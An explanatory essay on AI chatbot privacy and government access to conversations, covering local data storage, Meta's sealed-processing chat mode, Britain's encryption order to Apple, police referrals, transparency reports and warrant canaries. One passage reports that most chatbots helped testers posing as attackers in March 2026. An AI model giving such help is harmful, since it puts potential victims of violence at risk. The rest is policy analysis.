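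Some countries' laws push companies to store user data locally. Russia has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in Russia since 2015, and blocked LinkedIn the following year for not complying. Vietnam can order some foreign internet companies to store data locally. In 2018, China's cybersecurity law led Apple to move Chinese users' iCloud accounts, and the keys that unlock them, to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. Before that, Chinese police had to go through American courts to get the data. Local storage does not by itself give the state direct access, but it puts the records in a building that the police can enter.

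A local data centre can be a risk even if it stores nothing, because the model has to process each message in readable form. In 2025 OpenAI announced a large computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with G42, a company whose chairman is also the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. There is no public sign that the UAE's government will see anyone's conversations there. Still, OpenAI should publish which users' messages the cluster processes, who may enter it and who holds the keys.

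Governments often fund such projects. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* describes both informal pressure on companies and public investment in national computing power, which supporters call "sovereign AI". A provider that runs on subsidised machines may find it awkward to refuse the ministry that paid for them.

National versions of a chatbot could give a state direct access to citizens' conversations without any secret equipment. OpenAI's programme for governments, launched in 2025, offered to provide customised versions of ChatGPT to a country's citizens. In the company's products for large organisations, administrators can export their members' conversations, which is reasonable for an employer that must keep records. If a ministry were the administrator and citizens were the members, the ministry could export citizens' conversations in the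 same way. Anthropic refers agencies to the business customer, which helps a newspaper fight a demand, but under this arrangement it would send the police to their own government. The provider, not the state, should therefore be the administrator of any national version, and people should not have to log in with a national identity number.

Local resellers can also give authorities access to user data. If a telecom company bundles a chatbot with its phone plans, it learns which of its registered subscribers have accounts, and the security service may already have access to its network. Companies that build their own apps on a provider's model often store the conversations themselves, and the provider's rules on government demands do not apply to those records. Resale contracts should forbid partners from keeping conversations in high-risk countries and let the provider cut off the service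 immediately if a partner changes owners.

### Where the services are available

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve. In 2025 both lists left out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but included Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam. China also blocks ChatGPT. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by entities in unsupported countries such as China, partly because those countries' governments can force the companies to share data with intelligence services.

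American sanctions and worries about rivals probably explain these lists better than any assessment of the risk to users. Both included Saudi Arabia, whose agents infiltrated Twitter. The lists also don't show everyone who uses the services, since people in Tehran or Moscow can disguise their location. A provider should apply its rules for dangerous countries to these users too, even though it officially has no customers there.

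### Staying, serving from abroad or leaving

A provider that no longer trusts a government can stay and protest, serve the country's users from abroad, or stop serving them.

| Choice | What the state can reach | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under protest | Local staff, partners and stored data | They keep the service, but the state may read what they write |
| Serve from abroad | The connection and local payments | The state may block the service or punish people for using it |
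| Leave | Whatever the provider left behind | They lose the service and may turn to a domestic one that reports them |

Staying in a country under protest protects users only while the company can still speak publicly and refuse government demands. Telenor lost the ability to speak publicly within two weeks and apparently never refused a demand.

Google took the middle course in 2010, after hackers in China targeted the Gmail accounts of human-rights activists. It stopped censoring its search results and redirected mainland users to its Hong Kong site. China later blocked Google's search and email, so most people there lost both, but the company did not have to run a censored search engine or store its users' mail where the police could seize it.

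A chatbot provider's best default in a high-risk country is to serve users from abroad. The state then has no local staff to threaten or servers to raid, and people keep a tool that many of them use for medical questions, translation or schoolwork. The provider should accept payments that don't pass through a local bank, and offer a free version so that nobody needs to pay. It would still have to decide how to respond to demands and emergencies from that country, but it could do so safely.

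Leaving a country altogether makes sense when using the service is dangerous, for example because the police arrest people whose phones have the app. Otherwise, leaving mostly helps the company. In China, users who lose a foreign service will probably keep asking questions, but to a domestic chatbot whose provider must report illegal content.

A provider that leaves should let users download their conversations, warn them that the file could incriminate them if the police find it, and then delete the user data it still holds. It should have the deletion schedule in place before it announces its departure. Security services will rush to demand data once they know the deadline, and destroying data that an order already covers may be a crime in the company's home country as well.

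### Deciding in advance when to withdraw

Suppose a provider wants to open a sales office in a country with an elected government, a powerful army and a parliament that is debating a data-storage law. The provider should first assess what the state could take if the government fell next year. It would list every person, machine, partner and set of records it would have in the country, and assume the army would control them all. If the office holds only sales contracts and has a few employees with no access to conversations, the loss would be tolerable as long as the company could get those employees out. If the plan includes a local data centre, the army would gain every conversation stored there, so the provider should drop the data centre or stay out of the country.

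The provider should then find out whether the law already permits direct access. Published law may not reveal this, so it should ask telecom companies, local lawyers and civil society groups, who often know more. It should also estimate how fast it could leave. Selling Telenor's business took eight months from the announcement, but an AI provider with no local data should be able to shut an office in days.

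After that, the company can fix the events that would make it withdraw.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An order to give officials a link or login that works without a request for each case | Refuse, and remove staff and data before the order takes effect |
| A law requiring local storage of conversations | Serve from abroad |
| A coup, or the removal of independent judges | Close the office, stop disclosing data by default and shorten storage |
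| A threat to arrest an employee over user data | Get staff out first, then refuse |
| A state-linked owner takes over a local partner | End the contract and revoke its access |

The first condition would have applied to Telenor months before the coup, but Telenor might not have acted on it. Norway also requires phone companies to support interception, and Myanmar then had an elected government, so managers could easily have thought the order was normal. The condition should therefore depend on who controls the equipment. A system would be acceptable if it opened only when a company employee approved an order, but not if the army could use it alone.

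Companies will be tempted to explain away each event, especially where business is good. The board should therefore agree that the company will withdraw automatically unless the board votes to stay, and that any director who votes to stay must give written reasons. A court could later use those reasons, as journalists investigating Telenor have used its internal documents, and directors who know this may be less willing to sign them.

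## Holding less and handing over less

Telenor could hand over its customers' call logs because it still had them when the army asked. An AI provider can avoid this by deleting conversations early, or by processing them so that its own staff cannot read them. Christakis, in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that a conversation the provider cannot read is hard to refer to the police, obtain by order or lawsuit, or steal.

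A government can't get conversations that a provider doesn't hold, however it tries to capture the channel. A valid court order produces nothing, and neither does a threat to cancel a contract. A forged emergency request fails even if the employee who receives it believes it. An insider like Ahmad Alzabarah, the Twitter engineer accused of spying for Saudi Arabia, has no conversations to look up. If a government gets the reporting threshold widened, reviewers have nothing to apply it to. The American and European reporting mandates also depend on what a company already knows.

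Not having the requested data does not protect a company's staff, however. Brazilian police detained a Facebook executive in 2016 even though WhatsApp said it did not have the messages they wanted.

### Retention, memory and deletion

How much an order can obtain depends first on how long the provider keeps conversations. Under terms announced in 2025, Anthropic keeps the chats of consumers who let it train on them for up to five years, and most other consumer chats for about 30 days. An order could therefore obtain about 60 times as much history for a user who agreed to training. The company also keeps conversations flagged for breaking its rules for up to two years. A government looking for troublemakers would value those most, because the company has already picked them out.

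Providers have a good reason to keep some conversations. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker eight months before the killings, and a provider that had deleted everything after 30 days could not have looked at the case again. A sensible compromise is to delete conversations within weeks unless reviewers flagged them for serious violence, and to keep the flagged ones for a fixed period in a separate system that few people can open.

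Memory features, which carry facts about the user from one conversation to the next, make the data a provider keeps more revealing. Christakis notes that memory turns a transcript into a long-term profile. An official who obtains that profile can learn a person's job, friends, illnesses and opinions without reading two years of chats. When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, deleting a chat did not delete what ChatGPT had remembered from it. A provider could instead store the memory on the user's device and have the app send the relevant parts with each message. The company would then have no profile to hand over, though users who lost their phones might lose the memory too, which many would find annoying.

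Users can't rely on deletion alone. Without a judge's approval, American police can require a provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and for another 90 on request, while they seek a warrant or other order. The provider must then keep those records even if the user deletes them or they come from temporary chats.

Private lawsuits can have the same effect on millions of people at once. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, a duty that lasted until September. That December the court ordered the company to give the other side's lawyers 20 million conversations. Within three months the demand had grown to more than 100 million, according to Christakis. The conversations were de-identified, but people often identify themselves in what they write.

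A short retention period therefore protects what the provider has already deleted, but a court can stop further deletion overnight.

### What Signal and Google could not produce

A company can run a popular service while holding very little information about its users, as the maker of the encrypted messaging app Signal does. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed the company for information about two phone numbers, including names, addresses, payment details and internet address logs. Only one number had a Signal account. The subpoena could compel only existing records, and all the company had to produce was the date the account was created and the date it last connected.

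Google, by contrast, had answered thousands of geofence warrants before it moved location records onto users' devices. It announced the change in December 2023 and completed it in 2025. When *Chatrie* was decided the following year, Google no longer held the kind of record at issue. Pfefferkorn sees a lesson there for lawyers at AI companies, many of whom came from Google. She also quotes Jackie O'Neil, a Harvard law student, who argued that police are at the mercy of companies if they cannot compel those companies to retain or organise data.

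The police still have other sources of location data, such as mobile networks. They can also search a suspect's phone, but they need a suspect first, which they did not need for a geofence warrant.

An AI provider can copy only part of this. Phones can run small models that handle translation or simple drafting, but the strongest models need servers, which have to process each message in readable form. Even if stored chats were encrypted with a key only the user holds, the provider could still read each message as it arrived.

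### How Meta's private mode works

On 13 May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app meant to close that gap. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* describes it as a way to talk to the company's assistant without anyone else, including Meta, seeing the conversation. Mark Zuckerberg called it the first major AI product with no log of conversations on servers, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline.

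The mode relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot inspect. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, explains the steps. The user's phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the phone is running the real WhatsApp without showing whose phone it is. The phone then connects through a relay run by another company, so Meta does not see its internet address.

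Before sending a message, the phone requests a signed statement of the software the sealed environment is running and checks it against a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. If the software isn't in the log, the phone does not connect. Otherwise, it encrypts the message so that only the sealed environment can open it. According to Quartz (2026), the session ends and the system loses access to the messages when the user leaves the app or locks the phone.

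The log is an important defence against capture. If a government ordered Meta to install a version that copied messages, Meta would have to enter that version in the log, or phones would reject it. Outsiders could then see that the software had changed, though they might need time to work out how.

Software that classifies messages can also run inside the sealed environment. Meta designed its system so that the company cannot see the classifier's results, or the volume of traffic to the classifier, which might reveal them. The chatbot can therefore react to a threat, but no reviewer is alerted, so the company cannot report it.

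### What the private mode still exposes

When the assistant needs to search the web, it writes a query and sends it in readable form to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each no longer than 100 characters, does not link them to the user's identity, and lets users turn searching off. The police could learn from a query about the route of a banned march that somebody was interested in it, but they would not get a name unless the query contained one.

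Account and timing data may be more dangerous. WhatsApp accounts are tied to phone numbers. Because Meta issues the anonymous credentials, it may be able to see which accounts asked for them and when, and some answers return through WhatsApp's ordinary chat servers. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) lists the handling of such data among the points organisations should confirm before approving the mode for sensitive use. In Shi Tao's case, an internet address, not the text of an email, placed him at his newspaper's office. A provider should follow Signal and record no more than the day of a user's last connection.

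The phone is another weak point, because police who seize it may find screenshots or copied text. WhatsApp can also produce a report of what the user sent for private processing, including the messages. The report feature is off by default, and leaving it off is safer for anyone who fears a search.

Users also have to trust that outsiders can check the system. TechRepublic reports that in May the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public log and found that 30 were still at their starting point and the other 10 had not been set up. This suggests that the outside check was not working properly when the mode launched, though it does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

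Meta's threat model also excludes attacks in which Meta colludes with the chip makers, AMD and Nvidia. Cloudflare keeps the log and Fastly runs the relay, according to a security review by NCC Group (2025). All five companies are based in California. The design protects users by dividing knowledge among companies, but a single government could serve orders on all of them. There is no public sign that it has. A provider could make this harder by placing the relay and the log in different countries.

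| How the provider handles conversations | What an order can reach | Whether staff can report a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Stores them for years | The whole history and any profile | Yes |
| Deletes them after 30 days | The last 30 days, and anything under a preservation order | Yes, if they notice in time |
| Stores them under the user's own key | Account data, and new messages if the provider is made to copy them | Only if it scans messages as they arrive |
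| Processes them in sealed hardware and stores nothing | Account data, perhaps timing, and web searches | No |

### Britain's order to Apple

A government that cannot get data may instead try to weaken the design that protects it. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to most iCloud data, including backups and photos, on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot open it even with a warrant. In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. That February Apple stopped offering the feature in the United Kingdom.

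American politicians objected. President Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. Britain reportedly withdrew the notice and later issued another that covered only British users. Apple went back to court (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*).

For almost two years ministers refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple one (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Officials had already briefed newspapers, so the tribunal found that the government had not shown that confirmation would damage national security. The notice's contents remain secret,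 and the tribunal has not decided whether it is lawful. The main hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

In its case there, Apple questions whether the Act can regulate the security a company offers its customers and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than its aim requires, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. New British users cannot turn the feature on. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their accounts, but as of 19 November Apple had not set a deadline.

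If Apple keeps a key to users' data for British judges, a government with less independent judges can demand it too. The British government's spokesperson said that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or parcels and that "the online world is no different". This is a serious argument, since Britain's courts are independent and many of its targets are surely dangerous, but it doesn't remove that risk.

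Apple had only bad options, and it chose well by removing the feature openly instead of weakening it in secret. British users knew what they had lost, and people elsewhere kept their protection. An AI provider that received such an order should do the same. It might have less help than Apple, whose home government took its side. If the provider's own government issues the order, no stronger government will object on the company's behalf.

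### The warning that nobody can give

A serious drawback of sealed processing is that the provider can't see signs of danger. If OpenAI had used a mode like Meta's, nobody there would have seen the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations or had the chance to call the police. Encrypted messaging has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the person who receives a threatening message can report it, while a chatbot conversation has no human recipient.

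Private chats also make it harder to hold the company to account. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, told the BBC that users place "a great deal of trust in the AI not to lead users astray". If messages disappear, families may never find out whether a chatbot encouraged a suicide or helped to plan an attack, whereas the people suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge have chat logs to argue over.

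The model can do part of what a reviewer would have done. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said the model would err on the side of caution and refuse requests that could be harmful or illegal. It could also give a user in crisis a helpline number or urge them to call a friend. The interruption that Canada's Bill C-34 would require could happen entirely inside the sealed hardware. But refusals are not dependable, since most chatbots helped testers posing as attackers in March 2026. A user can also keep trying after a refusal, because the provider cannot ban someone for messages it cannot see. Providers should therefore use their most cautious settings in the private mode.

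In countries where a provider would not report users to the police anyway, sealed processing prevents few useful reports and protects users against everyone who might seize their data. It also takes away the provider's chance to warn a victim directly, but it makes sense as the default there. In Canada, it would prevent useful reports, and an attacker who reads the news will choose the private mode. Offering that mode in Canada is still defensible, because people need somewhere to discuss an illness or a bad marriage without a record, but it is also reasonable to give more weight to preventing another attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

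### Detection on the user's device

Some people hope to avoid this choice by having the user's phone check messages before encrypting them and report anything suspicious. In 2021 Apple announced a similar system, in which phones would compare photos bound for iCloud with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Security researchers warned of serious risks to security and privacy in a 2021 paper cited by Cheon and colleagues. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

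The capture risk is severe because a fingerprint doesn't reveal what image it came from. A government that slipped a protest poster onto the list would learn the name of everyone who had saved it. The phones' owners wouldn't notice, and the company might not either. The method is less suited to threats than to images, because threats have no fingerprints. The phone would need a classifier, which would raise many false alarms because attackers are very rare.

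Detection is much safer when the software reports nothing. Software on a phone or in sealed hardware can recognise a suicidal message and simply show a helpline number. A provider could also program the sealed hardware to release a conversation that met a published threshold, and the public log would record any change to the software. This is the best version of the idea, but it creates a mechanism that a state could order the company to adjust, as Britain did with Apple. Outsiders would also struggle to tell what a revised classifier was designed to detect.

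### Sending less in a justified report

Providers can still read most chatbot conversations, so they will keep making reports and must decide how much to include. Cheon and colleagues treat minimisation as a required condition, so a referral that includes more than it needs is unjustified even if the threat is real. They borrow the rule from American health privacy law, which limits many disclosures to the minimum necessary, and from the Stored Communications Act, whose emergency exception covers only communications "relating to the emergency". If the Act applies to chatbots, a company that attaches two years of unrelated chats to a report may be breaking the law.

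Company policies are much looser. Cheon and colleagues found that Anthropic's terms allow it to share information "including but not limited to" a user's inputs, outputs and actions. Microsoft says in one document that it may report "limited information" about crimes against itself or its customers, but another document allows it to share the contents of emails and stored files.

Suppose a provider reports a user in Canada who has written that he will stab his former manager on Friday. The police need the threatening message, when he sent it and enough of the surrounding conversation to judge whether he meant it. They also need a name, a phone number and a likely location. They do not need his payment records or his other chats.

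Cutting too much from a report can hurt the user. If he had asked the chatbot for help with a crime novel an hour before the threat, leaving this out would make him look guiltier, so the reviewer should include anything that casts doubt on the threat. A report can also contain too little information to act on, as many of those sent to the American child-abuse tipline did.

Investigators who want more should return with a warrant, or with an emergency request that the provider checks as usual. Meanwhile, the provider can preserve the rest of the account for 90 days and delete it on the normal schedule if no order arrives. This keeps the evidence available to the police but lets a judge decide whether they see it.

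The provider can also ask the police not to pass the report to other agencies, to use it only to prevent the violence it describes, to delete it if the user turns out to be harmless, and to tell the provider how the case ended. Police in a law-abiding country may agree to some of these conditions, particularly if the provider discusses them before an emergency.

### A court between the report and the punishment

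Cheon and colleagues distinguish preventing an attack from punishing someone for what they wrote, and they want a separate control on punishment. Their model is the American law that bars prosecutors from using records of drug and alcohol addiction treatment against a patient without the patient's consent or a court order. Congress adopted this protection in the early 1970s because people who feared prosecution would stay away from treatment.

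Under the federal regulations, a judge can grant such an order only if the crime is extremely serious, the records are likely to be of substantial value and investigators have no other effective way to get the information. The judge must also find that the public interest outweighs the harm to the patient and to the treatment programme. A similar test for chatbots would let prosecutors use a conversation against someone who had built a bomb, but probably not against someone who had raged at a sheriff for an evening.

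Legislators could not simply copy the law, because it also bars investigators from using treatment records to apply for a warrant. A report of a planned attack would be useless if police could not use it to get a warrant to search for the weapon. Cheon and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to cases where someone would be punished for the conversation itself.

In the Florida case, the woman wrote her threat only to Claude. Florida's law covers written threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, and Anthropic's reviewers did view hers, so prosecutors can argue that the law applies. On that reasoning, the company's own monitoring helps turn a private outburst into a crime. A judge might still allow the prosecution because she said she had bought a gun. French prosecutors faced a similar question about the man arrested in Strasbourg and dropped the case, but other prosecutors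 might have gone ahead.

A state can ignore all of these protections. The provider's conditions are requests, and it has no practical way to sue a foreign security service for breaking them. A law like the one on treatment records works only if judges enforce it, and the governments most likely to punish people for their conversations tend to control their judges. Even if an honest court excludes a conversation from a trial, a ministry can still use it to refuse that person a passport. The provider can stop sending reports to a police force that breaks its word, but this protects only later users, not the one already reported. When choosing what to send, reviewers should therefore assume that the police may ignore every condition.

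## Transparency reports, warrant canaries and notice to users

Police can ignore the conditions a provider attaches to a report, and a government can expand what it receives, without anyone outside noticing. Providers have three ways to make this harder to hide. They can publish transparency reports, which give figures on what a company has handed over. They can publish a warrant canary, a regular statement that no secret demand has arrived, so that its disappearance is a warning. They can also notify people that the authorities have requested or received their conversations.

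### What providers publish

AI providers publish far more about government demands than about the reports they make themselves. OpenAI reported 57 demands for account information and 13 for conversations in the second half of 2024, and about eleven times as many of each in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported no demands in the first half of 2025 and 22 in the second half.

Both companies also count the accounts affected, which matters because one demand can cover many people. The two demands for conversations that Anthropic received in late 2025 covered eight accounts. But neither company's figures show which countries sent the demands, so a reader can't tell a murder inquiry in Texas from a request by a security ministry.

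OpenAI has published one number for its own reports to the police, "over 200" for the third quarter of 2026. Rijo notes that the company did not name the agencies or say how many reports concerned a specific person or led to an arrest. OpenAI does give an exact count of its child-safety reports, 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months and that 42,000 appeals succeeded. It also publishes the number of child-safety reports it made, sorted by how it detected the material, but gives no figure for threats reported to the police. The Florida referral would not fit any of its current categories, because no government had asked for the conversation.

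OpenAI wrote that its referrals disrupt violent plots, citing two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, as Rijo summarises it, was about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

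Those dates put the arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began, and his case is not one of the 200 or so. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for almost two months over something he would never have done. Readers can't tell from the total alone which kind of referral is more common.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence and to pause some accounts, but Bot Mutiny notes that it has given no numbers for these measures. The report should include those numbers,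 because they would show how often the company tries something milder before it calls the police.

The law currently requires little transparency about what companies share with authorities. Canada's Bill C-34 would require companies to publish some referral figures, but it is not yet law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish the number of orders they receive from each member state, but not the number of reports they make under Article 18. Anthropic already publishes a report under the Act for "certain features" of Claude.ai.

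### A table worth publishing

A useful report would have a row for each combination of country, recipient and ground for referral. The invented figures below cover six months in which a provider makes 300 referrals.

| Country | Recipient | Ground | Referrals | Outcome | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Local and state police | Planned attack, target or date stated | 180 | 41 arrests, 96 closed, 43 unknown | 22 |
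| United States | FBI | Concrete preparation, no date | 60 | 12 arrests, 30 closed, 18 unknown | 9 |
| Canada | RCMP | Planned attack, target or date stated | 24 | 6 arrests, 11 closed, 7 unknown | 5 |
| Brazil | Federal police, through the FBI | Planned attack, target or date stated | 11 | Too few to divide | Fewer than 5 |
| 14 other countries | National police | Either ground | 25 | 5 arrests, 9 closed, 11 unknown | Fewer than 5 |

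The recipient and ground columns would reveal capture most directly. If reports to one country moved from the city police to an interior ministry, or if a new ground called "public order" appeared, journalists could ask why. The country column also helps people decide what to write. Open University's *Resisting Access Requests*, a guide for people who run online services, recommends transparency reports mainly so that high-risk users can see which governments are targeting them.

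A referral counts as an error if the police told the provider they had found no danger, or if the provider later decided it had misread the conversation. Police forces often won't reply, so the provider has to report how many outcomes are unknown. In the top row, 22 of 180 referrals were errors, or 12%. Leaving out the 43 unknown cases gives a fairer rate of 16%, although those cases may differ from the rest. An arrest doesn't prove that a referral was right, so the provider should update each row when courts acquit people or prosecutors drop charges.

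Small numbers can identify people. If a report lists one referral in a small country where newspapers covered one arrest, readers can tell who was referred. The provider should therefore hide any number below five and combine countries with very few cases. It must also avoid publishing a total that lets readers work out a single hidden number by subtraction. But these rules would shield a government that receives four referrals every half-year, because its figure would never be published. The provider can fix this by keeping a running total for each country across years and publishing it once it reaches five.

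A transparency report should cover everything the provider volunteers to a government, whatever the subject. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to report "any malicious activity" to the government, according to DW. That probably means mostly hacking, but the phrase is broad and the company agreed to it under heavy pressure. Counting only violent threats would leave out all of these reports.

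Outsiders can check a provider's figures only against a separate count, which police forces could provide by publishing how many referrals they receive from each company. If the RCMP counted 31 referrals in a period when the provider counted 24, someone would need to find out how the other seven reached the police.

### Demands that companies may not mention

American law restricts what a company can publish about secret demands. Without a judge's approval, the FBI can use a National Security Letter to obtain records such as phone numbers and email addresses, but not the text of messages. The letter usually comes with a gag order, which legally bans the company from revealing that it received the demand. *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (Wexler, 2014) reports that the FBI issued more than 15,000 letters about US persons in 2012. EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* (2014) says the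 Justice Department's inspector general had found systematic misuse of the letters, including requests based on activity that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech.

Gag orders also distort public debate. In 2017 the internet company Cloudflare revealed that it had received a National Security Letter in 2013. A congressional staff member had earlier insisted to its lawyer, Kenneth Carter, that the law did not allow such letters to a company like Cloudflare. Carter knew that Cloudflare had received one, but the gag order barred him from saying so.

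In January 2014 the government agreed to let companies publish the number of these demands in wide ranges starting at zero, and Congress wrote a version of the ranges into law the next year. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, so it could have received more than three times as many secret demands as the 75 ordinary demands for conversations that it reported for the same months. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024, using a narrower range that the law allows only after a year's delay.

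Twitter sued in October 2014 for the right to publish the exact number of national security requests it received. It lost in 2020 and again on appeal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. The appeals court accepted that precise figures could help foreign adversaries learn which services the government watches.

### How a warrant canary works

A company that expects a gag order can state publicly that it has received no warrants while that is still true. The online storage company rsync.net started doing this in 2006, stating that "No warrants have ever been served to rsync.net" or its employees. It added a digital signature and a recent news headline to show that the statement was current. If a secret warrant arrived, rsync.net would stop updating the page, and readers could infer that it had been served.

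Warrant canaries rely on the legal theory that a government can forbid speech more easily than it can compel a lie. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not punish a man for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate. Courts have sometimes allowed compelled statements, such as health warnings on cigarettes, but EFF notes that they have required them at least to be true. Forcing a company to keep publishing a canary after a demand arrives would make it deceive its customers. Wexler adds that the company was already publishing the canary before the government became involved, which weakens the government's argument that a gag covers only information it supplied itself.

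No American court has ruled on a canary, and many specialists doubt that one would survive a legal challenge. *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you* quotes Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of Signal, who wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had consulted thought the method would fail. Because the company has told everyone in advance what the canary's disappearance means, a judge could reasonably treat its removal as a coded message that breaks the gag. A court could also avoid deciding whether the government can force a company to lie by letting the company withdraw the statement with a neutral explanation, which would make the canary useless as a warning.

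EFF advises a company that receives a secret demand to ask a court to rule that the company need not publish a false statement. It suggests leaving a few months between the period a canary covers and the date of publication, to give the court time to decide. This advice is sound, but users would learn of a demand months after the company had complied with it.

Australia outlawed canaries for one kind of warrant, without having to force companies to lie. A 2015 data retention law created a special warrant for finding journalists' sources and made it a crime to disclose the "existence or non-existence" of one, so a company commits an offence even by truthfully stating that it has received none. Canaries therefore depend on strong constitutional protection of speech, which the states most likely to persecute critics don't offer.

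### What happened when canaries disappeared

Apple said in November 2013 that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had used to collect phone records in bulk. In September 2014 a journalist noticed that this statement was missing from Apple's two most recent reports. Wexler thinks this was probably a false alarm caused by a change in the reporting format.

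Reddit included a warrant canary in its first transparency report, in January 2015, and left it out of the next one, in March 2016. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users he had been advised not to comment either way, and many readers took this as confirmation that Reddit had received a secret request for user data.

Riseup, an email service used by activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016, which alarmed its users. A few months later, Riseup explained that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, one about an extortion ring and one about ransomware. The lapse was a response to real secret demands, but they had nothing to do with politics.

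In 2015 EFF and four partners launched Canary Watch, a website that tracked companies' warrant canaries. They stopped updating it in May 2016. Each company used its own wording and schedule, which made automatic monitoring difficult, and canaries lapsed and returned for ordinary reasons.

### How much a missing canary proves

Suppose a company publishes a canary every six months and receives a secret demand in 2% of these periods. The canary disappears in 90% of the periods with a demand. It also disappears in 5% of the periods without one, because someone redesigned the page or a new lawyer disliked the wording.

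Out of 1,000 periods, 20 have a demand, and the canary vanishes in 18 of them. It also vanishes in 49 of the 980 periods without a demand. So if the canary vanishes, the chance of a demand is 18 in 67, or 27%. This is far above the original 2%, but a false alarm is still more likely. A canary that stays in place is quite reassuring, since only two of the 933 periods in which it does so have a demand.

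| Assumptions | Disappearances with a demand, per 1,000 periods | Disappearances without one | Chance of a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands in 2% of periods, false alarms in 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Demands in 2%, false alarms in 0.5% | 18 | 4.9 | 79% |
| Demands in 0.2%, false alarms in 5% | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |
| Demands in 0.2%, false alarms in 0.1% | 1.8 | 1 | 64% |

Cutting false alarms improves a warrant canary the most. A company can do this by using fixed wording, publishing on a fixed date and naming the person responsible. Journalists can help by asking the company why a canary disappeared. A company that lost it in a website redesign will usually answer and restore it, whereas a gagged company can't.

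### Statements about what should never happen

A warrant canary is no use to a company that regularly receives secret demands. Microsoft told a court in 2016 that it had received 2,576 secrecy orders in 18 months, almost five a day, so it could not truthfully have said that it had received none. OpenAI now receives more than 30 government demands a week, and many probably come with gag orders. Anthropic could truthfully have published a canary about government demands in mid-2025, when it had received none for six months. It would have had to withdraw the canary by the end of the year, and its users would have learned only that the police sometimes investigate people who use chatbots.

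Cloudflare uses a better kind of warrant canary. It has stated, among other things, that it has never handed over its encryption keys, installed law enforcement equipment on its network or given any police force a feed of customers' content. Ordinary warrants do not make these statements false, so Cloudflare can keep publishing them however many it receives, and if one disappears, the reason is much more likely to be serious.

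AI providers could publish similar statements every month:

- No government can read conversations without a separate request for each user that our staff have approved.
- No government has chosen what our detection software looks for, apart from known images of child sexual abuse.
- We have never reported a user for political, religious or journalistic expression.
- No government employee reviews our users' conversations.

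The events these statements describe should be very rare, so even a modest number of false alarms makes a disappearance almost meaningless, as the table above shows. The provider should therefore have its lawyers settle the wording before publication and not change it afterward. It should also have executives in two or three countries sign the statement, as the storage company SpiderOak did with its canary, so that no single government could order all of them to keep signing.

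The wording must also rule out evasions. In June 2013, after newspapers revealed the American surveillance programme PRISM, Google, Facebook and Apple denied that the government had direct access to their servers. This was probably true, because the companies themselves handed over data from specified accounts under secret orders. Many readers took the denials to mean that the government received nothing. The first statement in the list avoids this problem by saying that the company answers requests one user at a time.

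Courts have not yet tested these statements, and a gag order could forbid a company to remove one. But the government would have to ask a judge to make the company lie to more than a billion people about something far more drastic than a warrant, and few governments with independent courts would be eager to do that.

### Telling users about demands

A transparency report doesn't alert individual users that they may need a lawyer. In the United States, police with a warrant can obtain the contents of an account without notifying its owner, so users usually find out only if the provider tells them. The people who defeated subpoenas over their criticism of American immigration enforcement could go to court only because they had heard about the subpoenas.

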